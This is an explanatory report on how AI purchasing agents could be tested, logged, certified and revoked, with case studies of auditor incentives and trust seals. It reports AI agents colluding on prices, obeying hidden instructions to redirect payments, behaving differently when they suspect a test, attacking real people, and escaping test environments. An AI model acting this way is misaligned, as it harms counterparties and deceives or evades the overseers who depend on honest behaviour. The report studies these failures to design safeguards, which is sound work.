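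Agents that each pass a test may also share weaknesses. In the 2026 competition, the attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model tested. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of being hijacked on a given day. If their failures are independent, about one agent is hijacked each day. If they all run on the same model and fall for the same message, there may be no failures for years and then 1,000 on one day. The average number of hijackings and each agent's test result are the same in both cases, but the second is much more dangerous for a supplier that deals with all 1,000 agents.

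### What happens in simulated markets

Some problems appear only when agents interact, as researchers have found in simulated markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents built on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices but couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They soon charged more than the competitive price, and small changes in the wording of their instructions considerably affected how much more.

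Agents can also agree openly on prices. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by the testing company Andon Labs, describes a simulation in which AI agents ran competing vending machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three rivals to charge the same prices. An agent like this could pass every test of whether it stays within its authority, because setting prices was its job. A tester would have to compare all four agents' prices to notice the cartel.

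Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a larger market in experiments with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The customer agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, giving fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers. Some customer agents also sent all their payments to a malicious business after reading its hidden instructions, though others resisted. In a market, the preference for early offers would reward suppliers for answering quickly instead of improving their valves or cutting their prices, but it would hardly matter in a test with one supplier.

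All three studies are simulations, and two used models that are now old, so their numbers may not apply to current agents. The studies still show why a pass criterion is hard to set. A certifier can count forbidden payments, but high prices alone don't prove collusion, because rising costs or a shortage of valves could also cause them.

Agent Reliability Profiles cover part of this problem. If several agents belong to one system, Hsu and colleagues would test the whole system, because agents might do together what none could do alone. For example, one might collect bank details, another prepare a payment and a third send it. They would also check who may delegate tasks and whether limits stop a fault from spreading. These tests are feasible when one company controls all the agents, but the manufacturer can't test the agents of a supplier it hasn't met.

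### When the agent suspects a test

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. An agent might behave better in mock purchases than in real ones, and passing more mock trials wouldn't reveal the difference. How much the suspicion changes behaviour is unclear, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little estimate of the effect.

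Suspecting a test can also make an agent behave worse. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real. A certifier should likewise fail a purchasing agent that commits fraud in a mock purchase, whatever reason it gives.

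### The case for narrow claims

Testing can still be useful, because the evidence mainly counts against broad claims such as "this agent is safe to deal with". Hsu and colleagues argue that a claim about one deployment, under stated conditions and for a limited time, can be tested, and disproved if it is false.

For example, the certifier could claim that version 1.4.0 of the supplier's quoting agent returns the correct catalogue price when a request arrives on a structured form. It could test this on 3,000 requests drawn at random from the previous year's orders. The form has no free text, which leaves little room for hidden instructions, and the sample resembles real work. If every price is correct, the 0.1% bound is reasonable until the version, the catalogue or the mix of orders changes.

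Retesting may be affordable too. If each mock request cost 2p, testing a new version would cost £60. Someone would still have to check the results, but a simple program could check catalogue prices.

Certifiers can make even stronger claims about limits that ordinary software enforces. Suppose the manufacturer's payment system rejects any order above £5,000, and the agent can't change that limit. The certifier can inspect the rule, try orders just below and above the limit, and check whether several small orders can get around it. A hostile message might lead the agent to attempt a £50,000 order, but the payment system would still reject it, so the certifier's claim doesn't depend on how the model responds to an attacker.

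The supplier may want to know more than these narrow claims cover. If the agents start discussing a year-long contract, the supplier would need to notice that the certificate no longer applies.

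## What would a certified agent have to report, and how fast could it be cut off?

Even a narrow claim about catalogue prices lapses when the supplier changes its quoting agent, and a certifier can't act on a change it hasn't heard about. It could therefore require operators to keep logs, record delegation, report incidents, announce changes and submit to retests. In the valve purchase, the duties might fall as follows:

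| Duty | Who holds it | Who sees the data | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs | Each agent's operator | An auditor, when investigating | A complaint or disputed order |
| Record delegation | Whoever grants the authority | The agent receiving the grant, and an auditor | A grant wider than the one before it |
| Report incidents | The operator, and anyone harmed | The certifier, affected companies and sometimes a regulator | Harm, or a near-miss |
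| Announce changes | The operator, with notice from its model and tool providers | The certifier | A new model, tool, set of instructions or owner |
| Retest | The certifier, with the operator's cooperation | The certifier, while relying parties see the result | A change, an incident or an expiry date |

The operator has most of these duties and a reason to neglect them, because it could lose the certificate by reporting an incident or a new model. The certifier therefore also needs information from companies that deal with the agent.

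### Tracing an order back to the request

Suppose the manufacturer asked for valves that can withstand hot water, but its order went through another company's sourcing agent and the wrong valves arrived. Each company's log may show only that its own software ran normally. An investigator has to connect the logs to find out where the requirement got lost.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose four kinds of record for this:

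- An interaction record contains the manager's request and any later approvals, as well as conversations between agents.
- A delegation record states who gave authority to whom, for what and until when.
- An action record describes what an agent did, as observed at the point where the action took effect.
- An authorization transition record describes a change in permissions, such as an approval for a higher price or a revocation.

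All the records of one job carry the same trace identifier, so an auditor can put them in order and look for the step where "hot water" disappeared. The delegation records would also show whether an agent had passed on more authority than it received. A supplier often can't check this itself. The IETF draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that often only the issuer's own policy stops a later grant from exceeding an earlier one.

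Kühlewind and Birkholz want a service independent of the agent to sign the records and enter them in a transparency log, because an agent's own account of its actions is weak evidence in a dispute. A simpler version lets each operator store its own records and send copies to the other side over the existing connection. The auditor then has to trust the operators more, though if an operator later changed a record, it would no longer match the copy already sent.

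Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the scheme can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with companies that all agree to falsify their records. It also works after the event, so the wrong valves would still arrive.

Storing the records is much easier than reading them. An agent that makes 50 connections a minute makes 72,000 a day. A person who spent one minute on each connection in a 1% sample would need 12 hours to check one day's records. AI companies have the same problem when they test their own models. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, told Congress that the leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor these tests. A certifier would probably also have to use AI systems for routine checks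 and save its human auditors for disputes.

Delegation records have no standard format yet, so a certifier that wanted them now would have to choose its own. In May, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a session on forming a working group. The IETF declined in July but held a "birds of a feather" session in San Francisco in November to test whether there was enough interest and agreement to start work. The agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions and gave the most time to the scope and charter of a possible group.

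### Which incidents an operator would report

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on incidents involving AI agents. According to CyberScoop, the guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

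NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices, from preparing for incidents to reporting them. The three on reporting are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. All ten are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they "may also apply to deployers". The manufacturer could choose to follow them for its purchasing agent, but the supplier couldn't use them to demand a report.

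The agencies' definition of a "control incident" would also be too narrow for a certifier. It covers significant actions that break the operator's controls and that nobody instructed the agent to take, such as unauthorised financial transactions. If the purchasing agent got around its £5,000 limit without being instructed to, that could qualify. But if it did so because of a hidden instruction in a supplier's message, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, and so not primarily as a control incident. The supplier's losses could be the same in both cases, so a certifier should require reports of both.

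The agencies' definition of a near-miss is more useful. If the payment system blocked a £50,000 order, nobody would lose money, but the attempt would show that the limit was the only thing preventing the purchase. Repeated attempts would be a good reason to retest the agent.

The agencies recommend several practices that would suit agents already in use: setting severity criteria in advance, running drills, building ways to block an agent quickly and giving outsiders a channel for reporting incidents. The reporting channel matters because outsiders, not auditors, reported the problems at DigiNotar, Symantec and Entrust. A supplier that receives 30 copies of the same order may notice the fault before the manufacturer does.

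Regulators and other operators need different information after an incident. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes formal reports to an authority from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge between companies, researchers and governments. If a hidden instruction hijacked the purchasing agent, a regulator would want to know who lost money and how much. Other operators would mainly need the text of the instruction, and need it quickly.

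Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but only for high-risk AI systems. The provider must report to the national authority as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Businesses that use high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

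The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems. Even then, an agent that buys valves would probably not count as high-risk, a category that includes AI used for hiring or for judging a person's creditworthiness. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty since August 2025 to report serious incidents without undue delay.

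Legal reports of this kind are for investigation and enforcement. They come too late to stop a faulty agent, which at 50 connections a minute could make 144,000 in two days.

### Changes that should lead to a retest

Some changes happen without the operator's involvement. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can gain new powers without any change to its code, when someone connects it to another tool or when a tool's provider changes the tool's description. For example, a calendar assistant might gain access to email or payments. The paper recommends a new approval, or new limits, whenever an agent gets a new tool, a tool's interface changes or the agent delegates to another agent.

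An operator can only announce changes it knows about, so the certifier could require it to use a fixed version of its model or to have a contract that requires the AI company to announce updates. Software could compare tool descriptions with saved copies every day. The integrity monitors proposed for the Agent Name Service would check published files in a similar way, but not the model. A new owner should also have to apply again, as Google's rules for certificate authorities suggest, because the certifier checked the previous owner's practices.

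A certificate may need to lapse even if the agent hasn't changed. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes four grounds for suspending or revoking an approval: a material incident, inaccurate or incomplete evidence, a change beyond the approved scope, and new thresholds from a regulator. It also proposes publishing each decision in a transparency log so that operators, insurers and regulators all see the same status.

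*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) argues that a certificate describes a product only at the moment of assessment. It discusses the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, and suggests certifying instead that a product is enrolled in continuous testing, in which an AI agent keeps attacking the product and reports any weaknesses for repair. This would handle improvements in attackers' models better than a yearly audit, but it would still depend on how strong the certifier's attacking agent was.

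Ordinary retests could be frequent, at least for narrow claims. A weekly test of catalogue prices, at £60 for 3,000 mock requests, would cost £3,120 a year. Broader tests would cost more, so the certifier would need to decide which changes require a full retest. If it left that decision to the operator, the operator might classify many model updates as minor to avoid a retest.

Procedures for the period between a failed test and a new certificate are less developed. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, finds no formal protocol for issuing certificates to agents, recertifying an agent whose monitoring data has drifted from its usual pattern, revoking a certificate in an emergency, setting grace periods, or replacing a suspended agent. Ruan promotes a blockchain system meant to fill such gaps, but the gaps matter whatever technology a certifier uses. If a certifier suspends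 the purchasing agent after it has ordered 400 valves but before it has paid, someone has to decide whether the order stands.

*Authorization Architectures* suggests four states for an agent (registered, active, suspended and retired) and keeps revocation separate from deletion so that the records survive. For example, a suspended purchasing agent could be barred from placing new orders while an employee completes the ones it had already placed.

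### How long a revoked agent can keep connecting

When a certifier revokes an agent's certificate, the parties that rely on it can find out in much the same ways as browsers learn about revoked website certificates. They can download a revocation list and keep a copy for a set time, or check the agent's status with the certifier's server at every connection. The certifier can also issue credentials that last only a few minutes, then cut an agent off by not renewing them.

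Suppose an agent makes r connections a minute, the certifier needs p minutes to publish a revocation, and relying parties keep a saved status for c minutes. In the worst case, a relying party saves the old status just before the certifier publishes the new one. The number of further connections the agent can make is then

N = r × (p + c).

If a revocation takes 5 minutes to publish and relying parties cache an agent's status for 60 minutes, an agent that makes 50 connections a minute could make up to 3,250 more (50 × 65) after the decision to revoke its certificate. If relying parties update at random times, the average delay is 35 minutes, and the agent makes about 1,750 more connections.

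The same formula works for short-lived credentials if c is the credential's lifetime and p is the time the certifier takes to stop renewals:

| Method | Longest delay | Further connections |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation list cached for 60 minutes | 65 minutes | 3,250 |
| Revocation list cached for 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 500 |
| Credential valid for 60 minutes | 65 minutes | 3,250 |
| Credential valid for 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 500 |
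| Live check at every connection | 5 minutes | 250 |

Live checks are the fastest method, but they put a heavy load on the status server. If 100,000 agents each made 50 connections a minute, it would receive about 83,000 queries a second. If the server didn't answer, relying parties would have to choose, as browsers do, between refusing honest agents and letting a revoked one through. Short-lived credentials avoid that choice, but honest agents would still lose access if the renewal server failed for more than a few minutes.

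The formula leaves out the time before anyone notices the fault. If an agent goes wrong at midnight and staff notice at eight in the morning, it will have made 24,000 connections. Noticing an hour sooner would prevent 3,000 of them, as many as replacing a 60-minute cache with live checks would. This is why the EU requires alerts within five seconds for trading algorithms, as well as a way to cancel their orders. A cap on the agent's total spending would also limit losses, both before staff notice the fault and before the cutoff takes effect.

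### A revocation can arrive and still not work

The table assumes that relying parties act on a revocation once they receive it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens if they don't. They studied gateways, which are programs that decide which of an agent's requests reach its tools. A revocation has to pass through six stages: the issuer records it, the issuer queues a message, a receiver acknowledges the message, the receiver stores it, the gateways start blocking the agent, and the agent's actions stop having any effect.

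Their main experiment used two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The researchers cut the link between one receiver and its gateways, then revoked the agent's authority and replayed 225 requests to change files or database records. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the issuer saw the delivery as successful. But the four cut-off gateways still allowed all 112 requests sent to them, and every one took effect. No requests took effect when the link worked.

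The 112 reflects how the researchers divided the requests between the gateways, not how often revocation fails in practice. Still, the result shows that an acknowledgement is poor evidence that an agent has lost access. Liu and colleagues found the same problem with a live agent that chose its own next steps. When revocation failed to reach a gateway, the agent made 344 further calls, and 145 of them changed something. When revocation worked, the gateways refused all 31 further calls.

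After revoking an agent's credential, a certifier should ask each gateway to confirm that it is blocking the agent, and test this by sending a harmless request with the revoked credential. A gateway that has lost its connection can't receive the revocation, so it would also need to stop accepting old permissions after a set time. That would interrupt honest agents during network faults.

An agent that has delegated work to sub-agents is harder to stop. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, cited by Blycha and colleagues, notes that someone may have to intervene with each sub-agent separately. Under the scheme Blycha and colleagues propose, revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, whether or not the agent cooperates. But a sub-agent could still use an invalid credential wherever nobody checked it. The operator could act more directly by isolating the computer the agent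 runs on. Blycha and colleagues report that the chip company NVIDIA says its Sentry hardware design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of it trying to leave its boundary.

### The cost of cutting off the wrong agent

A mistaken cut-off does more damage the faster and more thorough it is. If the supplier's quoting agent serves 2,000 customers, revoking its credentials by mistake would stop all of them from getting quotes. It would also stop any sub-agents whose credentials derive from the quoting agent's, and the services that depend on those sub-agents. Kolt warns that ending an agent's work in a high-stakes setting could cause significant economic loss.

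An agent could be wrongly cut off because of a typing error in the revocation list or a monitoring system's false alarm. A competitor could also deliberately send the certifier false incident reports, or an attacker could take over a certifier's account and revoke hundreds of agents at once. An attacker who can't break into the supplier's agent might find it easier to stop the agent by getting it revoked.

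Caching also slows recovery from a mistaken revocation. If the certifier withdraws the revocation after ten minutes, a customer that downloaded the list in that time may keep refusing the agent for the rest of the hour.

A temporary suspension needs much less evidence than a long revocation. Suppose a hijacked agent would do £50,000 of damage before anyone else stopped it, while each hour of wrongful suspension costs its operator £2,000. Let q be the probability that the alarm is real. A one-hour suspension is worthwhile if q × £50,000 is more than (1 − q) × £2,000, which holds when q is above 3.8%. A week-long revocation would cost the operator £336,000 if it were wrongful, so it is worthwhile only if q is above 87%.

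These invented numbers suggest a two-step rule. The certifier could suspend an agent for an hour on fairly weak evidence, and the suspension would end automatically unless a person confirmed it. A longer revocation would require stronger evidence, approval by two people and a quick appeals process. Competitors would be tempted to send false reports because suspension would require so little evidence, so the certifier would have to verify who was reporting and penalise repeated false alarms.

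Operators can also reduce the harm by planning ahead. Saul (2026), who leads an incident response team at AWS, advises companies to work out before an incident what they can isolate without disrupting normal operations, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. The supplier might find it can block its agent from accepting orders while still letting it give quotes. It could also keep an ordinary order form as a backup.

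### What the records reveal about people

This reporting creates a detailed record of what people and companies want, an objection Flanagan (2026) raised in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* Web tracking might show that someone visited several airlines' sites, while an agent's records might show that the person wanted a cheap flight that suited a medical condition and would get them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

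A person's agent might also look for affordable housing, manage an illness, help with a disability or work out whether its user can afford to retire. Each service the agent contacts needs only a small part of the user's information. But if the agent uses the same identifier everywhere, the services or a data broker could combine their records into a profile. The profile could include things browsing history often doesn't reveal, including the user's limits and the decisions the user would leave to software.

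Flanagan also questions how much of this identification is necessary. A service can confirm that an agent has permission to act without learning who granted the permission.

Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that their own records carry these risks. A trace identifier that passes between companies reveals that a larger job exists, roughly how large it is and who took part earlier. This could be commercially sensitive for the manufacturer. A supplier that saw the chain might learn which sourcing company the manufacturer used, and the logs could contain the highest price the manufacturer was willing to pay.

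Live status checks would let the certifier see whom the manufacturer is dealing with and when, a problem they share with browsers' revocation queries. To avoid this, the agent could fetch a signed statement of its own status every few minutes and show it to each supplier. The certifier would then know only that the agent was active. Downloaded revocation lists are private too, but revocations take effect more slowly with them.

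### How much the remedies would help

One remedy is to give the agent a different identifier for each service, known as a pairwise identifier. Two shops could then no longer match their records by identifier, though they could still match them by delivery address or card number. The method therefore protects someone searching for medical information better than someone buying shoes. Pairwise identifiers also make warnings harder to share. If one supplier reported agent "A17" for fraud, the report would not help other suppliers that knew the same agent as "K52". The certifier would need to keep a private table linking the identifiers and revoke all of them together.

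Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest a similar method for delegation chains. When a request leaves the manufacturer, an opaque code replaces the list of people and agents involved, and only the manufacturer's records link the code to the list. The supplier learns less, but an investigator depends on the manufacturer to keep the list and hand it over. The certifier could require the manufacturer to deposit a sealed copy of the list elsewhere.

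Verifiable credentials allow selective disclosure, so the agent could prove that it may spend £4,800 on valves without revealing its full limit or the manager's name. This seems the best remedy for routine purchases, because information the supplier never receives can't leak from its systems. But suppliers could refuse any agent that didn't reveal more, so the certifier or the law would have to limit what they can demand. Services could also identify the agent by its credential's signature if it showed the same one everywhere. To prevent this, the agent would need a fresh credential for each service or a type of signature designed to prevent matching.

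Another option is to keep the logs sealed until an incident. Kühlewind and Birkholz would allow operators to encrypt sensitive records so only a named auditor could read them, and to publish only a hash of a conversation. A hash is a short value that changes if anyone alters the text, and normally doesn't reveal it. But if a record contained only a price in whole pounds up to £5,000, an outsider could calculate the hash of every possible price almost instantly and see which one matched. Adding a long random value to each record before hashing would prevent this, but the time of the log entry would still show that an interaction took place.

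Sealed logs protect people only if the key is hard to misuse. An auditor who could open them alone might do so out of curiosity or under pressure from a government. The operator, the certifier and an independent body could each hold part of the key, and opening a log would require any two of the three parts. The certifier and the independent body could then open it even if the operator refused.

The drawback is that nobody would see patterns that cause no obvious incident. Four agents that agreed on prices might never draw a complaint, and their logs would then stay sealed. The certifier could still collect totals from each operator, such as average prices and the number of orders that the payment limit blocked, and ask for a log to be opened when the totals looked suspicious.

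## Who should certify agents?

A certifier that can inspect logs, order retests and suspend agents would have considerable power over the companies that run those agents, and there is no agreement on who should hold it. The candidates include platforms, certificate companies, testing firms, insurers and governments. A company relying on the certification would want to know what a candidate can find out about an agent, who pays it, what it can require an operator to do, and what it loses if it approves a bad agent.

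### What each candidate knows and risks

| Candidate | Knowledge of the agent | Incentive | Legal power | Liability for a bad approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform or card network | Sees what the agent does on its own service | Keep out fraud, and perhaps rivals | Its contracts | Some fraud losses |
| Commercial certificate authority | Knows the domain, company and stated permissions | Sell certificates | Its contracts | Usually limited by its terms |
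| Industry body | Relies on members and auditors | Keep its members | Only what members agree to | Usually little |
| Accredited private tester | Sees the agent under test | Keep the clients who pay for tests | Can withdraw its certificate | Usually limited by contract |
| Insurer | Sees test results and past claims | Avoid paying claims | Can refuse or cancel cover | Pays the claims it covers |
| Public authority | Can demand records if the law allows | Depends on politicians and budget | Can fine or ban | Often hard to sue |

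Platforms such as Visa, Mastercard and Amazon already act as certifiers, each on its own terms. They watch real purchases, so they can notice faults that don't appear in mock purchases. But they know little about what an agent does elsewhere, and Amazon has commercial reasons to refuse a rival's shopping agent.

The certificate authority DigiCert sells an AI Agent Passport. According to DigiCert's *AI Agent Trust Overview*, this is a signed file that lists the systems an agent may access, the operations it may perform, the organisation that owns it and the named person accountable for it. Customers can list agents in a private registry or publish them in DigiCert's public one. DigiCert also sells the software that checks passports and cuts off agents.

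The named person would be useful to the valve supplier, since most identity schemes identify only a domain. But the manufacturer states the permissions itself, and nobody tests whether the agent keeps to them. The manufacturer also sets the conditions for automatic revocation, so a careless operator could choose conditions that its agent would never trigger.

The Agent Name Service draft proposes that an industry body like the CA/Browser Forum decide who may register agents. The Forum's rules work because four browser makers can remove a certificate authority from nearly everyone's browser. No company has equivalent power over agent registrars yet. The large cloud companies could gain it by building a list of approved registrars into their agent software, but they also sell agents, and a small company such as a valve supplier probably wouldn't have a vote.

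Of the possible certifiers, only private testers routinely examine the agent itself. The Agent Reliability Profiles proposed for finance rely on them for the highest level of assurance, and AIUC-1 certificates depend on them too.

AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, also wants insurers involved, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges an agent. Suppose an insurer charges £6,000 a year for £1 million of cover and expects a 0.5% chance of a full claim, an expected cost of £5,000. If the true chance is 3%, the expected cost is £30,000 and the insurer loses £24,000 a year on average. A tester that charged £6,000 to certify the same agent would normally keep its fee even if it was wrong.

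However, insurers depend on their customers not all having accidents at once. If 1,000 agents with such policies ran on the same model and one hostile message hijacked them all, claims could reach £1 billion against £6 million in premiums. An insurer might exclude such attacks from its cover, and then it would have little reason to check for them. Liability insurance also pays only if the operator is legally responsible, so it wouldn't help a supplier that had no claim against the manufacturer.

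### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

Testers, certificate authorities and many auditors have a conflict of interest because the company they assess chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator.

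The system had formal safeguards. The regulator certified the audit teams and had to renew their certification every two years. Team members needed relevant degrees, an audit firm could work for a plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for false reports. Yet plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. Taking the measurements properly cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably not taking them all.

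The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For 233 of them, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. Other plants paid about 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

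Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Under the new rules, these false reports were 80% less common. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so picking more honest auditors doesn't fully explain the improvement.

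The plants' average emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, but they argue that the changes support one another. Higher pay alone, for example, wouldn't stop an auditor from writing a false report.

A similar scheme for agents could charge every operator a fee, pay certifiers from the proceeds and assign them at random. A second tester would repeat a fifth of the assessments. A certifier that faked 20 reports would then have only about a 1% chance (0.8^20) that none were rechecked. The supervisor could also check whether a suspicious number of agents passed by a narrow margin.

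But agents are harder to recheck than chimneys. Two competent teams with the same equipment should get similar pollution readings. If one certifier finds no successful attacks on an agent and another finds 13, the first may be dishonest, the second may have a better attacking model, or the operator may have changed the agent in the ten days between the tests. Both certifiers would need to test the same saved version, and the supervisor would have to compare their methods before cutting a certifier's pay.

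Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or have its electricity disconnected. An industry body has no such power over operators, who could leave and find a more lenient certifier. Funds raised for the study paid for the central pool, so the experiment doesn't show whether companies would accept a permanent fee.

### How a paid seal attracted the wrong websites

Lenient certification can attract bad companies, which is worse than just letting some through. TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's customers with other popular websites.

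The comparison covered about half a million sites. Edelman took the ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each sign-up form to see which forms led to junk mail. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware. Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which is a reason for some caution.

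SiteAdvisor marked 50 of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal (5.4%) as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The difference was smaller but still statistically significant among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail the tests in more ways than simple sites. The journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011), reports the same main result.

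A seal should make a visitor more confident only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy).

In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A well-informed visitor should therefore have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

Edelman attributes this to weak checks. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, and one of its fact sheets showed only two revocations in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. By Edelman's count, the share of untrustworthy members rose from 0% of 28 sites in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. That trend is less certain than the main comparison because it depends on assuming that sites that later behaved badly had always done so.

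TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every site it certified had to make changes first. Even if both claims were true, the certified sites could still be worse than average. The US Federal Trade Commission later accused the company of skipping promised annual rechecks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled, and the final order (FTC, 2015) bars it from misrepresenting its certification process.

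A fairer objection is that the seal covered privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor looked for junk mail and harmful downloads. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still meet TRUSTe's rules. Edelman replies that visitors treated the seal as a general sign of good conduct. An agent's certificate could mislead in the same way. If a supplier's software checked only whether a purchasing agent was "certified", it might accept a £5,000 order from an agent certified just for correct message formats.

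A stricter seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau, seemed to do better. Only three of its 287 certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy (1.0%), though with so few sites this could be chance. Applicants needed a satisfactory record of handling complaints and had to pass a more detailed review. BBBOnLine issued only 631 of these certificates, built up a backlog and eventually closed the scheme to new applicants. The backlog would be much longer for agents that change every week.

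The comparison between TRUSTe and agent certification is weaker if certification becomes compulsory. Dishonest sites could be overrepresented among TRUSTe's customers because sites chose whether to buy the seal. If every purchasing agent needed a certificate, honest operators would apply too, and the certificate's value would depend on how many bad agents failed the test. Testers can also run an agent to see how it behaves, whereas TRUSTe mostly read applicants' answers.

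Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for careless approvals and having them publish complaints. TRUSTe's terms told visitors not to rely on its certifications. If an agent's certifier used similar terms, the valve supplier could not recover its losses from the certifier if it relied on a wrong certificate.

### Who approves the certifiers

The usual way to address doubts about a certifier is accreditation, in which a national body, such as UKAS in Britain, examines the certifier's staff, methods and independence, watches some of its audits and reassesses it regularly. The body assesses the certifier against a published standard for a particular kind of work, so accreditation to certify office security is not evidence that a certifier can test agents.

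In AI, accreditation is furthest along for certifying how companies manage their AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies against the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. No equally accepted standard covers how an agent should behave towards a stranger, so accreditors have little basis for assessing those who certify such behaviour. Accreditation also normally lets clients choose and pay their certifiers. Gujarat's auditors filed false reports despite having official approval.

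The EU's AI Act uses a related process called conformity assessment, in which the provider of a high-risk AI system must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. An outside tester, called a notified body, may have to take part for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval under other EU laws. National authorities approve these testers and check their independence, but the provider can generally choose which one to hire.

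The provider then signs a declaration and adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but the provider can plan some changes in advance and have them assessed at the start. For the uses the Act lists, a notified body's certificate can last up to four years.

Neither system gives an agent permission to connect. An accredited certifier can confirm that the manufacturer manages its AI well, but the supplier doesn't have to act on that. The CE marking lets a provider sell a system in the EU but doesn't oblige anyone to do business with it. The Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet, and they probably wouldn't cover an agent that buys valves.

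### What the US government has taken on

The United States has so far chosen to support industry standards instead of certifying agents. In February 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched a programme described in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The programme helps industry develop standards, promotes US leadership in international standards bodies, supports open-source protocols, and funds research on agent security and identity.

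NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises "voluntary guidelines", along with security evaluations that could help consumers compare products. Published comparisons would give the valve supplier some of the evidence a certificate provides, but NIST wouldn't approve or reject any agent. Even voluntary guidelines can later influence purchasing requirements and regulators' decisions, so the law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part early.

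CAISI's position has since become less secure. By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which oversees the centre.

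ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the centre's officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or suppress its findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more influence and money.

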